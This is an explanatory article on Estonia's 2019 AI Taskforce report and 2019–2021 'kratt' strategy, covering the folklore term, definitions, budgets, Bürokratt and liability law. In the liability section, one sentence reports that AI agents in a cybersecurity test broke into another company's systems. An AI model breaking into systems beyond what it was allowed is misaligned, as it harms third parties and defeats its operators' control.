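# Estonia's 2019 Kratt Report and National AI Strategy, 2019–2021

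## The expert group and what it meant by "kratt"

Estonia's first national plan for artificial intelligence (AI) consists of two documents from 2019. In May an expert group led by the state's chief information officer, Siim Sikkut, and made up of officials, academics and company representatives, published its proposals as the *Report of Estonia's AI Taskforce* (2019). On 25 July the cabinet adopted *Estonia's national artificial intelligence strategy 2019-2021* (2019), which turned the proposals into a table of tasks, each with a responsible agency, a deadline and, where money was already available, a budget. Both documents cover government, companies, research and education, and law. Their main aim was to get Estonian public bodies and firms to use AI. Estonians know the strategy as "kratikava", the kratt plan. A kratt is a servant creature in Estonian folklore, and the expert group used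 its name for practical applications of AI.

By 2019, Estonia's roughly 1.3 million inhabitants could do most of their business with the state online. Separate agencies keep the government's databases and exchange data through a common layer, the X-Road. Since 2017, residents have been able to see on the state portal which institutions have accessed their records, although only four major agencies were part of that scheme by September 2019, according to AlgorithmWatch's *Automating Society Report 2020* (2020). The expert group regarded AI as the next upgrade of this "e-state". It was less confident about companies. Estonia ranked ninth overall in the European Commission's index of digital development, but twentieth for the use of digital technology in business.

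The country was also running short of workers. Its population was shrinking and ageing, output per head was about 77% of the EU average, and the expert group judged that putting more people to work could add almost no further growth. In the foreword, Sikkut presented AI as one way for fewer people to produce more. The group left retraining and the labour market out of its plan, partly because two other ministries were dealing with them and partly because it thought Estonia's problem was a lack of suitable workers.

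### From announcement to cabinet decision

Sikkut was Deputy Secretary General for IT and Telecom at the Ministry of Economic Affairs and Communications, which made him the Government CIO (chief information officer). The cabinet later put the Government CIO Office in charge of the strategy, so Sikkut, who had chaired the group that made the proposals, also ran the office that had to carry them out.

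The report dates the group's founding to the "beginning" of 2018 in its summary and the "middle" of 2018 in its introduction. On 27 March 2018, the Government Office of Estonia announced a joint project with the ministry and wrote that an expert group was still "to be created" (*Estonia will have an artificial intelligence strategy*, 2018). The project therefore dates from March and the group from some time later, which largely resolves the discrepancy. Kerikmäe, Minn and Pärgmäe (2019) date the group's formation to March in *Kuidas elada koos krattidega?* ("How to live with kratts?"), but they cite that same announcement. The Ministry of Justice (Justiitsministeerium) states in *Algoritmiliste süsteemide mõjude reguleerimise väljatöötamise kavatsus* (2020), a paper on the case for new legislation, that the two offices convened the group in August 2018, which fits the "middle" of the year.

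In October 2018 the Government Office put a legal analysis out to tender. Tallinn University of Technology and the law firm Tehver & Partners carried it out between December and April. The two leading lawyers, Kerikmäe and Tehver, presented its questions at a conference on kratts in Tallinn on 30 January 2019 (*Autonoomsete intelligentsete tehnoloogiate kasutamisega seotud õiguslikud küsimused*, 2019). The expert group's term ran to April, and its report came out in May. On 5 June the e-Estonia Council, the government committee that oversees digital policy, approved the action plan, according to Estonian World's *Estonia approves the action plan for implementing AI*. The cabinet made its decision seven weeks later.

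An annex to the report lists the group's seventeen seats, most with a named alternate. The state held nine. Three of these went to the ministry and one each to the Government Office, the Ministry of Justice, the Ministry of Education and Research, the Information System Authority, Statistics Estonia and the business-support agency Enterprise Estonia. The University of Tartu and Tallinn University of Technology each sent an academic, and Tallinn University sent a professor of human rights law. The IT industry's association, the technology company Veriff and the AI consultancy MindTitan had one seat each, and the consultancy EY had two. No trade union or consumer organisation had a seat. MindTitan sold AI systems, and the group later recommended grants for companies that develop them.

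EY held two seats in the group and also supported its work and prepared the report. Funding came from the EU's cohesion funds, through a programme for improving public administration. The Government Office published the Estonian original, *Eesti tehisintellekti kasutuselevõtu eksperdirühma aruanne*. The English version is abridged, and its chapter numbers jump from 2 to 6. The missing parts include a general chapter on AI and a comparison with other countries' plans.

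### The creature behind the word

In the folktales, a farmer makes a kratt out of hay or old household tools and gives the Devil blood to bring it to life. Some versions require three drops. In The Baltic Guide's *We know Estonia*, the maker works on the figure on four successive Thursday evenings and gives four drops in exchange for its spirit on the last. The Devil comes to a crossroads at night and takes the blood as security for the maker's soul. Some makers cheat him in the dark with red berry juice or animal blood. In "The Treasure-Bringer", a tale that W. F. Kirby printed in *The Hero of Esthonia* (1895) and Sacred-Texts reproduces online, an old man assures a ruined farmer that with a little prudence he can become rich and still keep his soul.

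Once alive, the kratt flew through the village at night as a glowing ball with a fiery tail and stole money or grain for its master. Even iron-bound chests could not keep it out. It could also do ordinary labour. Maarika Merirand, a consultant who retells the legend in *Kratid*, stresses the dangers that the kratt did only exactly what its master ordered and that it turned against him if it became idle. An owner who wanted to get rid of his kratt therefore set it an impossible task, such as building a ladder out of bread, until the hay caught fire and it burned up.

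English-language accounts translate the word as "gremlin" or "goblin", which loses most of this. According to Eesti Elu's *Kratid*, the image is so vivid to Estonians that the word served as a label in the early debate over whether AI should have a special legal status. e-Estonia, the state's showcase for its digital services, says only that the name was borrowed because the creature resembles AI. Sikkut was more specific, writing in the foreword that Estonia had to use the technology responsibly, "so that the kratts won't harm us if left unattended". The name was meant to promise a useful servant and to remind people that somebody has to watch it.

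He supported both halves with opinion figures. A third of Estonians believed that modern kratts could bring the country many benefits, and 67% expected the government to be rather careful with them. These figures are weak evidence because Sikkut named no pollster, date or sample and did not quote the questions. The two shares add up to about 100%, so they may be the two answers to a single question, with twice as many people choosing caution as benefits. They may also come from separate questions, with many people answering yes to both. Statistics Estonia's *Nearly half the people in Estonia use artificial intelligence* (2025) doesn't settle this, because people can use a technology and still want the state to be careful with it.

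The folktale's warning about neglect has a technical counterpart. Developers fit an AI model to data from a certain period, and its predictions get worse if circumstances change and nobody updates it. The expert group warned that an unmaintained model could behave unexpectedly or at least lose accuracy, and it noted that Estonia had not yet started any separate work on the problem. Unlike a kratt, which turns on its owner when it has nothing to do, a neglected model causes harm while it is being used.

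The legend is misleading in other ways. The kratt in the tales always brings back the grain, while the AI applications the group described are right only some of the time. The group gave the example of a chatbot that understands 80% of what customers write, and noted that a model may turn out to be less than 50% accurate and so not worth developing further. The kratt in the tales also has a spirit supplied by the Devil and can turn hostile, but the group's lawyers concluded that AI applications are human tools without intentions of their own, now and in the foreseeable future. Finally, the tales and Sikkut's "us" both put the owner in danger. When a public body uses AI, a mistake may first harm someone else, such as a jobseeker or a farmer who has no say in how the system works.

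The kratt's literal obedience is the hardest feature of the legend to match to AI. An ordinary computer program follows its instructions to the letter, so in this respect the legend describes conventional software better than it describes AI. The expert group used "kratt" only for systems in which nobody has written the instructions out.

The government kept the word "kratt" in the Estonian title of its next plan, "Kratikava 2022-2023", which the OECD lists in English as *National AI Strategy 2.0* (2025). The title of the following plan, *Tehisintellekti tegevuskava 2024–2026* ("AI action plan"), does not use the word.

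### What counts as a kratt

When the project began, "kratt" had a different meaning. In March 2018 the Government Office described kratts as "fully autonomous information systems" and wanted a bill that would allow them in all areas of life. The people who started the project used the word for any fully automatic system, whatever its range of abilities. The expert group dropped this meaning during its work. "Strong" AI, which could solve any task as a human can, did not exist, so the group decided to limit itself at first to narrow AI, which performs one limited task.

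The expert group defined a kratt as a practical application of AI technologies, in the narrow sense of AI, that performs a specific function. For AI itself, it used the EU's definition at the time, which described systems that show intelligent behaviour by analysing their environment and making decisions, with some independence, to meet certain objectives. A kratt can be pure software or part of a machine such as a drone or a driverless vehicle. The typical example is a chatbot that handles customers' simpler problems.

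A definition based on "intelligent behaviour" would exclude little, because the phrase is about as vague as the term it is supposed to explain, as the group acknowledged. A contrast with ordinary software narrows the meaning more. A conventional program follows a programmer's instructions, whereas a kratt has no strictly prescribed logic and has to reach the right solution through machine learning. Kerikmäe and colleagues made the same distinction, and in 2020 the Ministry of Justice included it in its own definition, under which a kratt is autonomous, can learn, and does things that people traditionally did.

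In machine learning, developers collect examples for which they already know the answer. A program then repeatedly adjusts the numbers in a mathematical model until its answers agree closely enough with the known ones, and the developers can then apply the model to new cases. People choose the examples, the goal and the type of model, but no one writes the resulting rule, which is a large set of numbers that may be very hard to interpret. Marten Kaevats, the Government Office adviser who later sat on the expert group, had this in mind in 2018 when he called AI algorithms a "black box" and said that even their creator is not always sure why they reached a decision.

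The group's list of the state's kratts included a system that uses satellite images to check whether farmers have mown their meadows. The Agricultural Registers and Information Board, which pays farm subsidies, uses it. The system fits the group's definition. Its task is single and limited, and although a programmer would struggle to describe how mown grass looks from orbit in every month and every kind of weather, a model can learn the difference from images of fields whose condition is already known. The group also wrote that the kratts then in use in the public sector did not make decisions independently and only helped people decide faster and better.

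The expert group cited fines from speed-camera photos as an example of automatic decisions in practice, lawful because the Traffic Act permits this use of personal data. People wrote the rule behind such a fine, which is that a driver whose measured speed is above the limit has committed an offence. Applying that rule requires no learning, so the decision to fine is not made by a kratt. The software that reads the number plate could be a kratt, since it may well use machine learning and the group counted number-plate recognition among the AI applications of Estonian companies. The Ministry of Justice separated algorithms whose parameters a human sets completely from self-learning algorithms, which change their parameters as they learn, and observed that the traditional systems for automating official decisions are of the human-set kind.

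Under the March 2018 meaning, both answers would be reversed. The system that issues fines without an official's involvement would count as a kratt because it is fully automatic, while the meadow detector would not, because it leaves the decision to an official. In narrowing the word, the group also shifted its meaning from systems that act alone to systems that learn. This shift explains how two seemingly conflicting statements in the report can both be true, that the public sector had no fully autonomous systems and that cameras led to automatic fines. The first statement holds if it refers only to kratts.

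The new definition left out simple automated systems that can still seriously harm people, for instance by wrongly stopping a benefit, so the Ministry of Justice chose the wider term "algorithmic systems" for its 2020 proposals. The definition was also hard to apply. One institution started a project late because its staff could not agree on what "kratt" and "machine learning" meant.

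## The measures for government, companies and skills

### Testing widely before choosing

In 2019 the expert group (called Estonia's AI Taskforce in the English version of its report) did not know which kratts would be useful in Estonia, and it planned around this uncertainty. Its evidence for large benefits was global. It cited the McKinsey Global Institute's estimate that AI would add 13 trillion dollars to the world economy by 2030, but Estonian agencies could not use this figure to work out where to begin. The group also conceded that adopting AI might not yet bring an organisation much economic benefit.

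An organisation can avoid that risk by waiting until the technology matures, but the group argued that a country that waits may fall behind permanently, so the state should carry part of the risk of starting early. Several other countries had begun with a long-term vision, but the group thought Estonia could not write a useful one until it had seen what worked locally. It proposed two years of pilot projects and basic training, followed by a long-term strategy in 2021.

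The group argued separately for running pilots in a wide range of fields. It reasoned that public bodies had already found possible uses in many fields, that no field clearly stood out, and that picking a few priorities would hold the others back. According to Estonian World, the group also expected wide testing to identify the areas that would benefit most.

The weak point of supporting more projects is that a fixed budget leaves less money for each, and some may fail only because they were too small. The group's best answer was that most obstacles were common to all fields. An overview of the state's data, for instance, helps the road administration as much as the health insurance fund. This argument holds for data, training and procurement rules, but not for grants, because money given to one project can't be spent by another. The group was also more selective than it sounded, since it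 singled out language technology for support so that people could use the new services in Estonian.

Little can be learned from pilots unless someone measures their results. The group's proposed indicators counted institutions and software components, and the group suggested only that a method for assessing impact "could be established". The government put such a method on a list of guidance materials. The OECD's catalogue entry for the strategy, *National AI Strategy 1.0* (2025), records no evaluation of the strategy as a whole.

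In 2026 the government took the opposite approach, a narrow one, with a new programme called Eesti.ai. In the Government of Estonia's *Government launched the Eesti.ai initiative together with leading entrepreneurs*, council member Sten Tamkivi said the aim was to focus on a small number of high-impact projects. estonia.ee's *Estonia launches AI initiative to double productivity* contrasts this with "spreading resources thin". The expert group had wanted to test widely first and plan for the long term afterwards, so the change does not prove it wrong. But the long-term planning came late. In mid-2021, *National strategies on Artificial Intelligence* (Van Roy, Rossetti and colleagues, 2021) gave 2022 as the year for the long-term strategy, and the next plan again covered only two years.

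The group wanted the state to adopt AI first for two reasons. Government already had digital records that could be used to train models, while many companies did not, and other countries paid little attention to the public sector in their plans, so Estonia could stand out there. Public bodies were to act as a "smart customer", one that knows enough about AI to decide what it needs, order it and supervise the work. Their orders would give Estonian developers business, and companies could reuse any software the state published.

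### Retraining and social effects

The expert group left out retraining and the wider social impact of AI because the Ministry of Social Affairs and the Ministry of Education and Research were working on these matters and Estonia was short of suitable workers. Early in the report, the group saw no present need for additional activities on retraining, but later it wrote that companies and the state had to plan for more retraining and more money for it.

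The labour shortage is a poor reason for leaving out retraining. A country can be short of data scientists and have redundant customer-service staff at the same time, and retraining is one way to give available workers the skills employers need. In the OECD's 2026 economic survey of Estonia, Russo, Mollins and Rispal cite a forecast that close to a quarter of the additional IT specialists needed by 2027 will come from retraining. They also found that Estonia's skills programmes still favoured young people and higher education over the existing workforce.

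Their figures also partly support the group. Under 10% of the workforce was at high risk of automation in 2022, somewhat below the OECD average, so the group had some grounds for not expecting mass job losses from the AI it knew. But about a third of Estonian workers, compared with 26% across the OECD, had jobs in which generative AI (which produces text and images) could double the speed of at least a fifth of their tasks.

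The strategy left the matter to other ministries, which would have worked better if it had included some link to their plans. Its table assigns tasks to six agencies, but none to the Ministry of Social Affairs.

Besides jobs, "social impact" includes the effects on people whom a kratt assesses, such as the jobseekers whom the Unemployment Insurance Fund profiles. The group dealt with some of these effects under law and ethics, and the government planned guidance on responsible development and principles for using data. Still, AlgorithmWatch found in 2020 that public discussion in Estonia focused on the opportunities, and that people acknowledged the risks but didn't discuss them widely.

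### Six obstacles in government

From interviews and early projects, the expert group identified six obstacles in the public sector: awareness, skills, funding, technical launch, sustainability and data.

Many managers had no clear idea what a kratt could do for their institution, so officials who wanted to try one struggled to get resources. The group proposed a course for managers called "Why is data science necessary?" and a public website listing every project and a contact for it.

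Institutions named a lack of skills more often than any other obstacle. Some projects had stalled for over a year because the institution did not want an outside project manager and could not hire a specialist. Staff who ran public services did not know what AI could do, and IT staff did not know the services well enough to spot a use for it. The group wanted a chief data officer in every ministry to mediate between them.

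Fear of failure held back funding, because an institution that used EU structural funds might have to return the money if its project failed. The ministry had already avoided this problem in one scheme, which supported prototypes and preliminary analyses with up to 100,000 euros and required no refund after a failure, because the experience was still valuable. The scheme ran until 2020, and the group asked for flexible money for risky projects after that. This request follows from the pilot-first argument, since an institution that must return the money when a project fails will mostly test things it already expects to work.

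The "technical launch" problem was mainly duplicated work. Institutions planned similar projects without knowing of each other and rarely reused what the state had already bought. The group proposed reusable components. For example, an institution that needed speech recognition would order a basic module as part of a real project. The state would publish the code, and the next institution would train the module on its own recordings instead of starting again. The suggested components included ones for chatbots, translation, transcription and the labelling of images, video and sound.

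It also called for "sandboxes", test environments in which institutions could temporarily use computing power and software. *Estonia*, by the European Commission's AI Watch, lists regulatory sandboxes, where a regulator supervises tests or relaxes rules, among the strategy's measures. However, the expert group had written that it saw a need for technological sandboxes rather than regulatory ones.

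The group wanted to attach conditions to grants to keep models from getting worse after launch. Each project would need software to monitor the system in use and a plan for continuous development, and the institution would have to pay for upkeep from its own budget or apply for more money. The government scheduled the technical requirements for funding from 2021 onwards, too late to cover the pilots of 2019 and 2020.

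The last obstacle was data. The state had no central overview of the data it held. In health care, free-text fields in patients' records held up projects, and cleaning up poor data could take up much of a project's budget. The group therefore proposed grants for data audits, which are short studies to check whether the necessary data exist before anyone pays for a pilot. It also wanted every new government IT system to store its data in a form that later kratts could use.

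### Bürokratt

Supporting many projects in many institutions may leave each institution with a separate chatbot, and citizens then have to know which one to ask. The expert group proposed Bürokratt to solve this problem. The name is a play on "bureaucrat" and "kratt".

In the 2019 concept, a person makes a request in Estonian through a single interface. The kratt that receives it passes the conversation and the necessary data to the kratt of whichever institution handles the next step, and so on until the matter is settled. The group preferred ten cooperating chat kratts to a single large one because the others would keep running if one broke, and institutions could replace their own as the technology changed. Estonia's separate but connected databases follow the same principle.

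In the long term, the owner would also authorise the assistant to carry out certain transactions. It would then deal with the state's systems machine to machine, without the owner having to think about it. The group had limited itself to narrow AI, and each kratt in the network would still perform one task, but together they were supposed to handle almost anything a citizen needs from the state.

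The group described Bürokratt as a system architecture, an ecosystem and a user interface, which left it unclear what to build first. The government set deadlines of December 2019 for a more detailed concept and September 2020 for a pilot, and made the budget depend on the concept.

The concept paper came out in February 2020 under the English name #KrattAI. It opened with an assistant that renews a woman's passport before she has finished her morning coffee. The concept changed how people would reach the state. According to the extract in ComplexDiscovery's *What is Kratt?*, they would speak to it through any device and any widely used virtual assistant, and a government assistant might be needed only as an interim step. Global Government Forum's *Estonian citizens to access public services through virtual assistants* (2020) quotes Sikkut as saying "we don't offer an interface", because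 people would use the phone or smart speaker they already had.

The technology site Verdict expected difficulties with Estonian speech recognition and with making the system work on every device. Speech recognition was partly outside the government's control, because Amazon and Apple decide which languages Alexa and Siri understand.

### Companies

Many Estonian companies had to digitise their work before they would have any data for a kratt to learn from. The existing digitalisation scheme had enough money for about 20 companies, all in manufacturing. The expert group asked for 50 million euros over 2019–2021 and wanted the scheme to include retail, transport and construction. The Government of Estonia listed the same 50 million in its table, but the actions listed with it were to continue the existing scheme and prepare new ones for the period from 2021.

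Companies needed different kinds of help. Large exporters usually had data and money but knew little about AI and disliked unproven technology, so the group proposed training and working examples for them. Young, fast-growing companies would gain little from using kratts, but some were developing them and needed money to turn an idea into a product. The group considered this stage riskier for AI than for ordinary software, because a developer may discover only during a pilot that the model is not accurate enough to sell.

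It therefore asked for two new grants, with companies paying 30% of the cost. The first would support at least 40 pilots with up to 50,000 euros each, 2 million in total, and the pilots were not expected to make a profit. The second would support at least 20 products with up to 200,000 euros each, 4 million in total, and these had to be profitable after two years.

The government kept the 40 pilots and the 20 products but did not set aside the 6 million euros. It planned to have new measures ready by November 2020 and until then referred companies to two existing grants. One was the development voucher, which paid at most 20,000 euros, two fifths of the proposed pilot grant. When the group wrote its report, companies could use the voucher to pay a research institution but not an IT specialist. About 3 million euros remained, enough for 150 full vouchers, so the problem was how little each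 voucher paid.

The other, the product development grant, paid up to 200,000 euros, but its budget of 1 million euros covered only five grants of that size, a quarter of the 20 products. Only small and medium-sized manufacturers could apply, which ruled out firms that only write software. The government was right that AI projects could be eligible for these grants, but the expert group had already judged that no existing measure supported research-intensive AI development and pilots. The government planned to change the eligibility rules if necessary, but this would not have enlarged the budget. In 2021, Van Roy and colleagues still listed the same vouchers and grants as the support for companies.

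Two other proposals linked companies to the state and the universities. An innovation competition would give up to ten teams about 100,000 euros each to develop ideas based on government data. A "digital innovation hub" for AI would help companies find researchers and funding. The group wanted the state to pay for the hub's launch because EU money was not yet available.

### Skills and research

Estonian universities trained too few AI specialists, and the expert group attributed much of the problem to doctoral studies. The state paid doctoral students 660 euros a month, plus another 440 for some in priority fields, far less than they could earn in the IT industry. Training too few doctoral students also leads to a shortage of lecturers later, and the group blamed the shortage at the time on neglect in the 1990s and 2000s.

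The group proposed hiring 8 senior lecturers and having at least 50 master's students and 20 doctoral students specialising in AI within two years. Its cost estimates do not quite fit these goals. It budgeted 2.5 million euros for doctoral students, assuming that universities would admit five a year for four years. That would give only ten after two years, so the other ten would have had to be students already enrolled. It estimated that the lecturers would cost 0.8 million a year. If all eight were hired at the start, they and the doctoral students would cost 5.7 million over four years, more than the roughly 5 million the group gave for the whole package. The government adopted the numbers of lecturers and students as goals and asked the Ministry of Education and Research to prepare budget proposals.

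Some measures did have funding. The University of Tartu had a contract to train at least 50 master's students in data science between 2020 and 2023, for about 1 million euros, or 20,000 per student. It admitted the first students in autumn 2020. The expert group welcomed the programme but called it a one-off, short-term measure. The state was also funding three university research groups, one each in AI and machine learning, data science, and human-robot cooperation.

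Estonia joined the consortium behind LUMI, a supercomputer in Finland, in June 2019. The expert group had estimated that taking part in European supercomputing would cost 2 million euros, and the government budgeted that amount for 2021–2026. This was one of the few new proposals to be funded in full.

The government set aside up to 300,000 euros for an online course for the general public, to start by April 2020. Tallinn University of Technology launched an Estonian version of Finland's "Elements of AI" course in November 2019, aiming to reach 1% of Estonians. The government also planned to add AI to the materials of ProgeTiger, the national technology programme for schools, by the end of 2020, without a separate budget.

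### Where the 10 million euros would go

The government promised to invest "at least 10M euros" in the strategy over 2019–2021, but it did not publish the calculation behind that figure. The strategy has 52 numbered lines, 30 of them about the public sector. Only eight have an amount in the budget column, and two of those are for the same online course. The amounts that fall within the three years add up to about 9.7 million euros, counting the course once.

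| Measure | Million euros, 2019–2021 |
|---|---|
| Three university research groups, 1.5 million a year | 4.50 |
| STACC, a competence centre for machine learning and data science | up to 3.00 |
| Research on AI in public administration (RITA programme) | 0.81 |
| Pilot projects in public bodies, 2019–2020 | at least 0.50 |
| LUMI supercomputer, 2021 only | 0.33 |
| Online course | up to 0.30 |
| Master's programme at Tartu, 2020 only | 0.23 |
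| Total | 9.67 |

The sum is approximate because it mixes upper limits with minimum estimates. Counting the online course twice would bring it to 9.97 million, which may be a coincidence. Including the payments for LUMI and the master's programme after 2021 would bring it to 12.1 million. The OECD's catalogue lists 3.5 million a year, or 10.5 million over the three years, without a breakdown.

STACC and the research groups account for 7.5 million euros, more than three quarters of the total. STACC, which two universities and several IT companies founded in 2009, helps companies develop research-based products. Nearly nine tenths of the money is for measures that the government listed as already existing. Russo and colleagues describe the strategy as a 10-million-euro plan that focused on public-sector pilots, legal and data rules, and research. That is a fair description of its 52 lines,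 but the pilots account for about 5% of the money.

Half a million euros would pay for five pilots at the maximum grant of 100,000 euros. The expert group had estimated that reaching the government's target of 50 kratts would take an initial investment of 7–8 million euros. Denmark, with four to five times Estonia's population, set up a fund of about 27 million euros for AI in its municipalities and regions over 2019–2022, more than fifty times the Estonian figure.

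The comparison is somewhat unfair to Estonia, because 0.5 million was a minimum and institutions could apply for more. The government also said that its table showed existing funding, not needs, and promised to report additional spending afterwards. Much of the public-sector work, such as writing guidelines or changing grant conditions, mainly required officials' time.

Some of the group's main proposals, however, needed new money. In July 2019 the government committed only to preparing budget requests, by February or March 2020, for the chief data officers, the data audits, the innovation competition, the AI hub, the lecturers and the student places.

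## Who is liable for what a kratt does

When a self-learning system causes damage, the victim may not be able to tell whether the developer, the data supplier or the user made the mistake. Estonia first planned to address this with a general law on liability for algorithms, nicknamed the "kratt law". By 2018, a year into the public debate, opinion leaned towards one such law instead of separate rules for each sector, according to *AI and the Kratt momentum* by Invest in Estonia, the state investment agency. The most discussed idea was to give algorithms a legal status similar to a company's, so that the algorithm itself could owe damages. The agency considered this one of the more future-proof options and wrote that a draft bill should enter parliament by June 2019.

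In the May 2019 report, Estonia's AI Taskforce concluded that the country did not need a single "kratt act", legal personhood for AI or a central register of autonomous systems. Instead, it wanted to amend existing laws to remove rules that stood in the way of kratts, make clear who is liable, and restrict uses that would probably do serious harm if the state did not step in.

### The case against a new legal person

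The lawyers argued that kratts are human tools and will remain so for the foreseeable future. A kratt performs tasks that people set, so it directly or indirectly expresses a human intention, even if its owner has left it a lot of freedom. They added that there were no known "super agents", meaning systems that act independently and have intentions of their own. They concluded that the law should address people and the organisations they run, because nothing else could sensibly bear a duty.

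They also doubted that personhood would achieve anything, writing that it would create "illusionary legal certainty" and leave the questions of liability open. A comparison with companies supports their view. A company can pay damages because its owners have put money into it, but an algorithm has no money unless the law makes somebody provide it. Lawmakers would then have to decide who pays in and how much, which again means deciding who is liable.

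A rule that the user always answers for the kratt would give the victim one defendant instead of several who blame each other, just as legal status for the kratt would, and the user usually has some assets. For riskier uses, the group suggested voluntary or compulsory liability insurance.

The claim about super agents looks weaker now than it did in 2019. In July 2026, AI agents undergoing an OpenAI cybersecurity test broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, according to an investigation by the evaluator METR. Such agents can clearly do things their operators did not intend, whether or not they have intentions in the full sense.

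Most of the lawyers' conclusion doesn't depend on that claim. A dog has wishes of its own, but its keeper can still have to pay for a bite, because the duty comes from keeping the animal, whether or not the dog was doing what the keeper wanted. The group mentioned animal husbandry as a model for stricter liability. The argument about money doesn't depend on the claim either, since an agent with intentions but no assets still can't compensate anyone.

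Criminal liability is harder to assign, because many offences require intent. The group wanted to hold the person behind a kratt liable by widening "instrumental execution", the rule for someone who commits an offence by using another as an instrument. This covers a thief who sends a kratt to steal, but not a case where an agent breaks into a computer and nobody wanted it to, because nobody has used it as an instrument in that sense. A prosecutor would then need an offence based on carelessness, or something like the group's other proposal, which would make it a crime to create a kratt that endangers property or the environment.

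The group objected to a register of systems without legal personality, calling it "unreasonable anticipatory regulation". It thought open standards and exchange of information would be enough.

### Who would answer for the damage

Under the group's proposals, a kratt's actions would count as those of whoever uses it. A public body that exercises public power through a kratt would be liable for its actions under the State Liability Act, and could not avoid liability by blaming the developer's mistake or faulty data. If the body had not done enough to ensure that the kratt worked properly, both before launch and during use, the law would treat the damage as wrongfully caused. Companies and private individuals would also be liable for the kratts they use.

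For private users, the group started from the principle that whoever benefits from self-learning software should bear the risk of its errors, even unpredictable ones. Taken literally, this means strict liability, or liability without fault, which a defendant can avoid only by proving force majeure. Estonia's Law of Obligations Act already imposes strict liability for especially dangerous things and activities, but the group saw no immediate need to add kratts to those provisions. It left judges to decide case by case whether a kratt was dangerous enough for strict liability, named medical applications and service robots as candidates, and asked for more analysis of uses that affect life and health.

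This fits badly with the group's wish for legal clarity. A company that buys a delivery robot cannot know whether careful operation will protect it from liability until a court has ruled on a similar case, and in a small country that may take years. The group wanted to wait because the market was only beginning to develop, so legislators would have had to guess which kratts would prove dangerous. That was reasonable in 2019. The group's comparison with cars was less convincing. It argued that software, like a motor vehicle, is not a threat in itself, but also noted that many legal systems count motor vehicles among the sources of increased danger.

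A user who has paid damages might recover some of the money from the developer or manufacturer. A manufacturer is liable for defective products, but it can avoid liability by proving that nobody could have detected the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge available when the product went on sale. Consumers who sue a manufacturer directly have to prove the damage and its cause, and the group feared that this would be too technically difficult for them. It recommended reviewing the burden of proof.

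The remaining proposals concerned administrative procedure, the rules by which authorities reach decisions. Many of these rules assume that a human acts at each step, for example by signing a document. The group wanted to abolish such requirements wherever people's rights did not depend on them. There was a precedent in the courts, where the law had allowed automation in the fast-track procedure for payment orders since 2014.

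### A wrong benefit decision

The Estonian Unemployment Insurance Fund is a good test of these rules. Its system decides whether a person is entitled to benefits, how much they receive and for how long. AlgorithmWatch reported in 2020 that, according to Erik Aas, a member of the fund's council, 50% of decisions were fully automated. The Unemployment Insurance Act permits such decisions, and the fund tells people about the automation when they apply and again on the decision itself. Suppose the system refuses a woman's claim because several months of her employment are missing from a database.

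The refusal counts as the fund's own decision, so she can challenge it as if an official had signed it. The fund cannot refer her to the software company or the agency that keeps the database instead. If she lost money, perhaps because she fell behind on her rent, she may claim compensation. The fund would have caused that loss wrongfully if it had never checked how its system handles incomplete records.

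The answer is less clear if the fund tested the system carefully but missed the error. The group ruled out blaming the developer or the data as an excuse, but it also linked wrongfulness to insufficient precautions and did not explain how much a careful authority would owe. The fund could try to recover its costs from the developer under their contract, but that would not affect her claim. Criminal law would not apply, because nobody used the system to commit an offence.

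All of this would also apply to a system with fixed rules, which is not a kratt in the group's sense, but the evidence would differ. The fund can show which fixed rule the woman failed to meet, but it may have nothing comparable to show if it used a learned model. In a 2020 paper on algorithmic systems, the Ministry of Justice (Justiitsministeerium) cited a case from Houston, where a school operator had used an algorithm in ending teachers' contracts. In court, the operator could not explain how the algorithm worked and argued that the technology was not under its control. Under the Estonian rules, the argument about control would fail, but the operator would still be unable to explain the algorithm.

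General law can help people harmed by a badly designed system even if it has no rules on AI. Pilving, who chaired the administrative law chamber of Estonia's Supreme Court, describes a case about a police portal that refused incomplete applications. Long waiting times kept an applicant named Tammer from getting a psychiatrist's certificate in time, so the portal blocked the application. The court excused the delay because the Administrative Procedure Act obliges authorities to accept incomplete applications and set a deadline for the missing documents. Tammer won, but the majority did not find the portal's design unlawful, and the ruling did not require the police to change it. Only a dissenting opinion held that such portals should accept incomplete applications.

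### What became of the kratt law

Once a general liability law was no longer under consideration, "kratt law" became the name for a package of amendments that the government planned to send to parliament by June 2020. *A Kratt as an Administrative Body* (Pilving and Mikiver, 2020) mentions the same deadline and includes the Administrative Procedure Act among the laws to change. Mikiver was an adviser at the Ministry of Justice. The paper also notes that parliament had already authorised automated decisions in 2019 for taxes, environmental fees and unemployment insurance. Agencies could therefore get permission one field at a time, but a general amendment would make that unnecessary.

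The deadline passed without a bill. On 14 August 2020, two months after the package was due in parliament, the Ministry of Justice published its paper on algorithmic systems. Estonian ministries write such papers as a first stage, to describe a problem and compare possible solutions before drafting a law.

The government had asked for the amendments needed to bring AI into use, but the ministry began with the harm that algorithms had done abroad. In Sweden, a faulty algorithm with an error rate of 10–15% had stopped payments to 70,000 unemployed people. In Spain, 500,000 people had missed out on help with their electricity bills, and a court case over publication of the algorithm's code was still going on. Austria's employment service used a model that marked down women, disabled people and people over 30, and counted children against mothers but not against fathers. The ministry argued that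 the state had a duty to regulate because it would be unfair to leave the people affected to protect themselves.

The ministry also saw a constitutional limit. Under Estonia's constitution, the state may exercise power only on the basis of law, so every automated decision has to comply with the law. Someone, or a learning system, must therefore turn the law into an algorithm. The ministry, quoting the courts' yearbook for 2019, said this is often impossible because many statutes set broad aims, give officials discretion or use open concepts such as "overriding public interest". A tax official, for example, may have to judge whether a scheme the legislature never imagined is legitimate planning or abuse. The expert group's plan to delete needless human steps therefore suits calculating a benefit much better than, say, making a decision on land use.

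Meanwhile, the European Union had started work on its own rules. The Ministry of Economic Affairs and Communications' *Estonia's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy (Kratt Strategy) for 2022–2023* still listed the amendment on automated decisions, along with participation in drafting the EU's AI Act and the development of civil liability rules for AI. In its next plan, the ministry (Majandus- ja Kommunikatsiooniministeerium) described active participation in EU and Council of Europe negotiations during those years to protect Estonia's interests. A bill on administrative procedure reached parliament but lapsed when the parliamentary term ended, according to the University of Tartu law faculty's opinion, *Arvamus eelnõule "Haldusmenetluse seaduse ja avaliku teabe seaduse muutmise seadus"* (2026).

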